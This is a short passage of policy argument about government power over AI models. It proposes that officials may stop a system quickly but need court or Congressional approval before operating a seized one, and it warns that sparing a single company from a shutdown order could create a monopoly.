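The choice is less severe if lawmakers separate the power to stop a system from the power to use it. Wrongly switching off a model does harm, but the company can usually switch it back on after a judge reviews the order. An official who takes over a model, however, gains its abilities and may use them before a judge reviews the seizure. It would make sense to let officials stop a system first and defend the decision within days, but to require approval from a court or Congress before they operate one they have seized. Officials could also use the power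 to stop systems to decide who gets to operate one. A government that shuts down every leading model except one gives that model's owner a monopoly, so an order that spares a single company needs as much scrutiny as a seizure.
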